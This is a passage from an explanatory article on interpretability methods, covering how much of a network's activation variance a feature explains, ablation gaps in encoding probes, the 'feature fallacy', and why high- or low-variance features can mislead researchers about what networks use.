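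This correction worked because the researchers had designed the task and knew which four inputs mattered. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the inputs to a feature such as sentence structure, let alone of the ways a network might combine them.

### Frequency, position and architecture

The variance a feature explained also depended on how common it was. In another experiment, a network learned two easy and two hard features. One feature of each kind was present in half of the examples and the other in 10%. The network had perfect accuracy on all four, but the rare features explained less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic, as it did for the grammatical features in BERT. If both shifted the activations equally far, the rare feature would explain 36% as much variance as the common one (0.1 × 0.9 against 0.5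 × 0.5). Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks also learn rare features later, because fewer training examples contain them.

They also tested transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. These transformers read a string of letters and reported eight of its features in sequence, in an order that varied between 128 datasets. Near the output, features reported earlier generally explained more variance, and so did simpler ones. However, the researchers measured each feature when the network reported it, so these are shares of the variance in different sets of activations. This makes them weaker evidence than the first experiment, which measured both features' shares of the variance in the same layer.

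The number of possible answers also mattered with English sentences. Near the output, a noun's identity explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural. This makes sense because the network has a separate output for every possible answer and has to distinguish them all.

Easy features do not always explain the most variance. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Both learned colour first and shape last. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, which build up an image from small patches, but shape explained the most in ResNets, whose layers add their results to their inputs. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the possible answers to two per feature, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in ResNets. In the simple network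 with an easy and a hard feature, moderate dropout combined with certain training algorithms could also make the hard feature explain more variance than the easy one by the end of training.

These reversals make the effect hard to correct for, because the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the architecture, the training method and the other features in the task. Dividing the variance explained by easy features by ten, for example, would work only if they always explained ten times too much. Lampinen and colleagues see no immediate way to use their findings to improve existing analyses.

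All these networks were small and performed artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues of a larger classifier trained on photographs, in which simple features also tended to matter more to the classifier's decisions. Variance could therefore be a better guide to importance in some realistic networks than in these experiments. But researchers would have to establish this for each network, since the experiments show that a feature's variance need not reflect its importance, even when features are uncorrelated.

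### Reading a small ablation gap

In the earlier examples, a feature could have a small ablation gap because another feature predicted it well. The hard feature had a small gap even though nothing else in the regression predicted it and one output depended on it completely. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a feature is unimportant. A probe could decode phones from the top layers of the speaker-identification network, although they accounted for a negligible share of the variance. Those phones might be useless to the network or essential to some of its answers.

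*ICON decomposition* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts that networks rely on, still defines a concept's importance as its share of the total variance in a layer. By this definition, the hard feature would be about a tenth as important as the easy one. The method also reports residual variance, which it can't assign to any concept on the researcher's list. This is a useful sign that the list may be incomplete, but a small residual doesn't mean that the missing concepts are unimportant. If a researcher had left out the hard feature, the residual would have grown by only about 5 percentage points.

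Methods that simplify activations can lose a hard feature entirely. Lampinen and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the last hidden layer to the few directions with the most variance. With two directions, the network identified the easy feature perfectly, but with fewer than four, it identified the hard one no better than chance. In networks with up to four easy features, each additional easy feature pushed the hard one into a direction with less variance. In a network with hundreds of features, an important one could therefore easily lie in directions that nobody inspects.

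Removing the hard feature and measuring the loss in performance would show that it matters, but only if someone thought to remove it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to test using regression, clustering or principal components, which favour features with high variance. Even if each test is sound, the tests may therefore leave out some features. Ignoring variance would not solve this. The simple network has only two outputs, so all but two of the dimensions in its last hidden layer have no effect on its answers. A method that treated all dimensions alike would mostly describe irrelevant ones.

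Lampinen and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data, as an extreme case. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the same step would have produced on the original data. A system built this way could use a feature at every step even though neither a linear decoding probe nor an encoding probe would find it. Such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may lead real networks to use simpler formats.

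### The feature fallacy

High explained variance can also mislead, because many different sets of features can make exactly the same predictions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against taking a good fit as evidence that the activations encode the particular features in the regression. They call this mistake the "feature fallacy", a term they credit to the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen.

The features W (word group) and G (grammatical category) from the constructed example show how this happens. We can replace them with their sum and their difference:

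S = W + G, D = W − G

S is +2 or −2 for the 90% of words where the group and the category agree, and 0 for the exceptions. D is 0 for those 90% and +2 or −2 for the exceptions. One could call S the word's typical category and D its irregularity, and both would sound like reasonable features.

Nothing is lost in the exchange, since W = (S + D)/2 and G = (S − D)/2. Any activation of the form aW + bG equals

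((a + b)/2) S + ((a − b)/2) D

so a regression on S and D makes the same prediction as one on W and G for every word. The ablation gaps, however, are different. S and D are uncorrelated, with variances of 3.6 and 0.4. If x = W, then x = S/2 + D/2, and S contributes 3.6/4 = 0.9 of the variance and D contributes 0.4/4 = 0.1. The same calculation for the other two activations gives:

| Activation | Gap for W | Gap for G | Gap for S | Gap for D |
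|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = W | 0.36 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| x = W + G | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| x = W − G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, one researcher would report that the activation depends only on word group. Another would report that it depends mostly on typical category and slightly on irregularity. Both regressions explain 100% of the variance, and testing them on new words can't distinguish them because their predictions are identical there too. One could prefer W because it explains x by itself, but that is a preference for simple descriptions, and the fit provides no evidence for it. One would choose S in the second row for the same reason.

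Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a penalty on large weights reduces the ambiguity without removing it. The penalty depends on the scale of the features, so ridge regression would make different predictions if we multiplied G by 10. But if we divide S and D by √2, the sum of the squared weights is the same as for W and G, so ridge regression makes identical predictions from either pair, whatever the strength of the penalty. The same is true of infinitely many other pairs.

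The fallacy matters less when researchers leave out whole blocks of features. Without a penalty, replacing the columns within a block by an equivalent set doesn't change the block's ablation gap. For example, describing 251 speakers by 251 other independent combinations of the same columns would leave the speaker block's gap unchanged. The gap would change if the new features combined columns from different blocks, as S and D combine word group with grammatical category. The result for a block therefore depends on its size and on where the researcher draws the boundary between, say, syntax and vocabulary.

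Kriegeskorte and Douglas also describe a related mistake, the "single-model-significance fallacy", which is to treat a model as supported because it explains a significant amount of variance. Even a bad model can explain significant variance if it has many weights to adjust. They recommend comparing several models by how much of the explainable variance each one predicts. This can eliminate poor sets of features, but it can't distinguish between sets that make the same predictions.

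### Features left out

An encoding probe controls only for the features it includes. Shen and colleagues state that their results are conditional on their five blocks, and that factors outside the blocks can still affect the results. In audiobook recordings, for example, each reader may have used a different microphone. If the activations reflect the sound of the microphone, the speaker block can predict that variance, and its ablation gap will include it. Adding a microphone block couldn't fully solve this, because the two effects can't be separated for a reader who always used the same microphone.

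Leaving out a feature can raise or lower another feature's gap. In the constructed example, leaving out W raises G's gap from 0 to 0.64 when x = W, and leaving out G lowers W's gap from 0.90 to 0.10 when x = W − G.

In a regression without a penalty, omitting a feature that is uncorrelated with all the included ones doesn't change their gaps and only adds to the unexplained variance. Lampinen and colleagues could therefore measure the easy and hard features without including the irrelevant inputs. Researchers who generate their own data can make every feature they know about uncorrelated with the others, but they can't assume this of features in recorded speech or published text.

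High unexplained variance shows that the features don't fully account for the activations under the chosen kind of regression, but not what is missing. Low unexplained variance doesn't prove that the list of features is complete either. A regression of x = W on S and D leaves no variance unexplained, even though W is not on the list. In the experiment with odd and even sums, a researcher could include the hard feature, correctly labelled, and still explain none of the variance of the count, an activation that helps to compute that feature.

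### Questions that variance answers

These results would discredit encoding probes only if the share of variance a feature explains were supposed to measure how much the model uses that feature. Shen and colleagues explicitly say that their method is observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations. They claim that phones and acoustics explain more of the variance in wav2vec2's activations than speaker identity does, and the experiments with easy and hard features don't contradict that. But they introduce the method by asking about the "relative importance" of speaker and phone information, and readers could easily take the shares of variance as an answer to that broader question.

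Lampinen and colleagues don't think their findings make such analyses useless. The features that explain a lot of variance in their networks do affect the output, but it is a mistake to assume that the other features don't.

Variance also has practical consequences. Since the hard feature shifts the activations less, a smaller change is enough to reverse the network's answer about it. A researcher looking for the answers that are easiest to corrupt by disturbing the activations might therefore start with low-variance features. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this as a reason to see the differences as real properties of the network. They still call these differences biases because they distort researchers' conclusions about the network's computations.

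A feature's share of variance can also help predict what other systems will learn from the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that depended on both features. The features predicted the label equally well in the training data but predicted different labels in the test data, so each classifier's test answers showed which feature it relied on. The classifiers used the two features about equally when both had been weak predictors in training, but relied much more on the easy one when both had been strong. Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimise squared error when reconstructing activations, so Lampinen and colleagues expect them to favour features with high variance and possibly neglect others that matter to the output.

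Finally, variance is suited to measuring how much two descriptions of the same data overlap. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) predicts brain activity from the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B, from a set of interpretable semantic representations called SCRIBE, and from both together. The shared variance estimates how much of LLaMA's success in predicting brain activity SCRIBE can reproduce. This estimate doesn't require knowing whether the brain uses any individual feature in either set.
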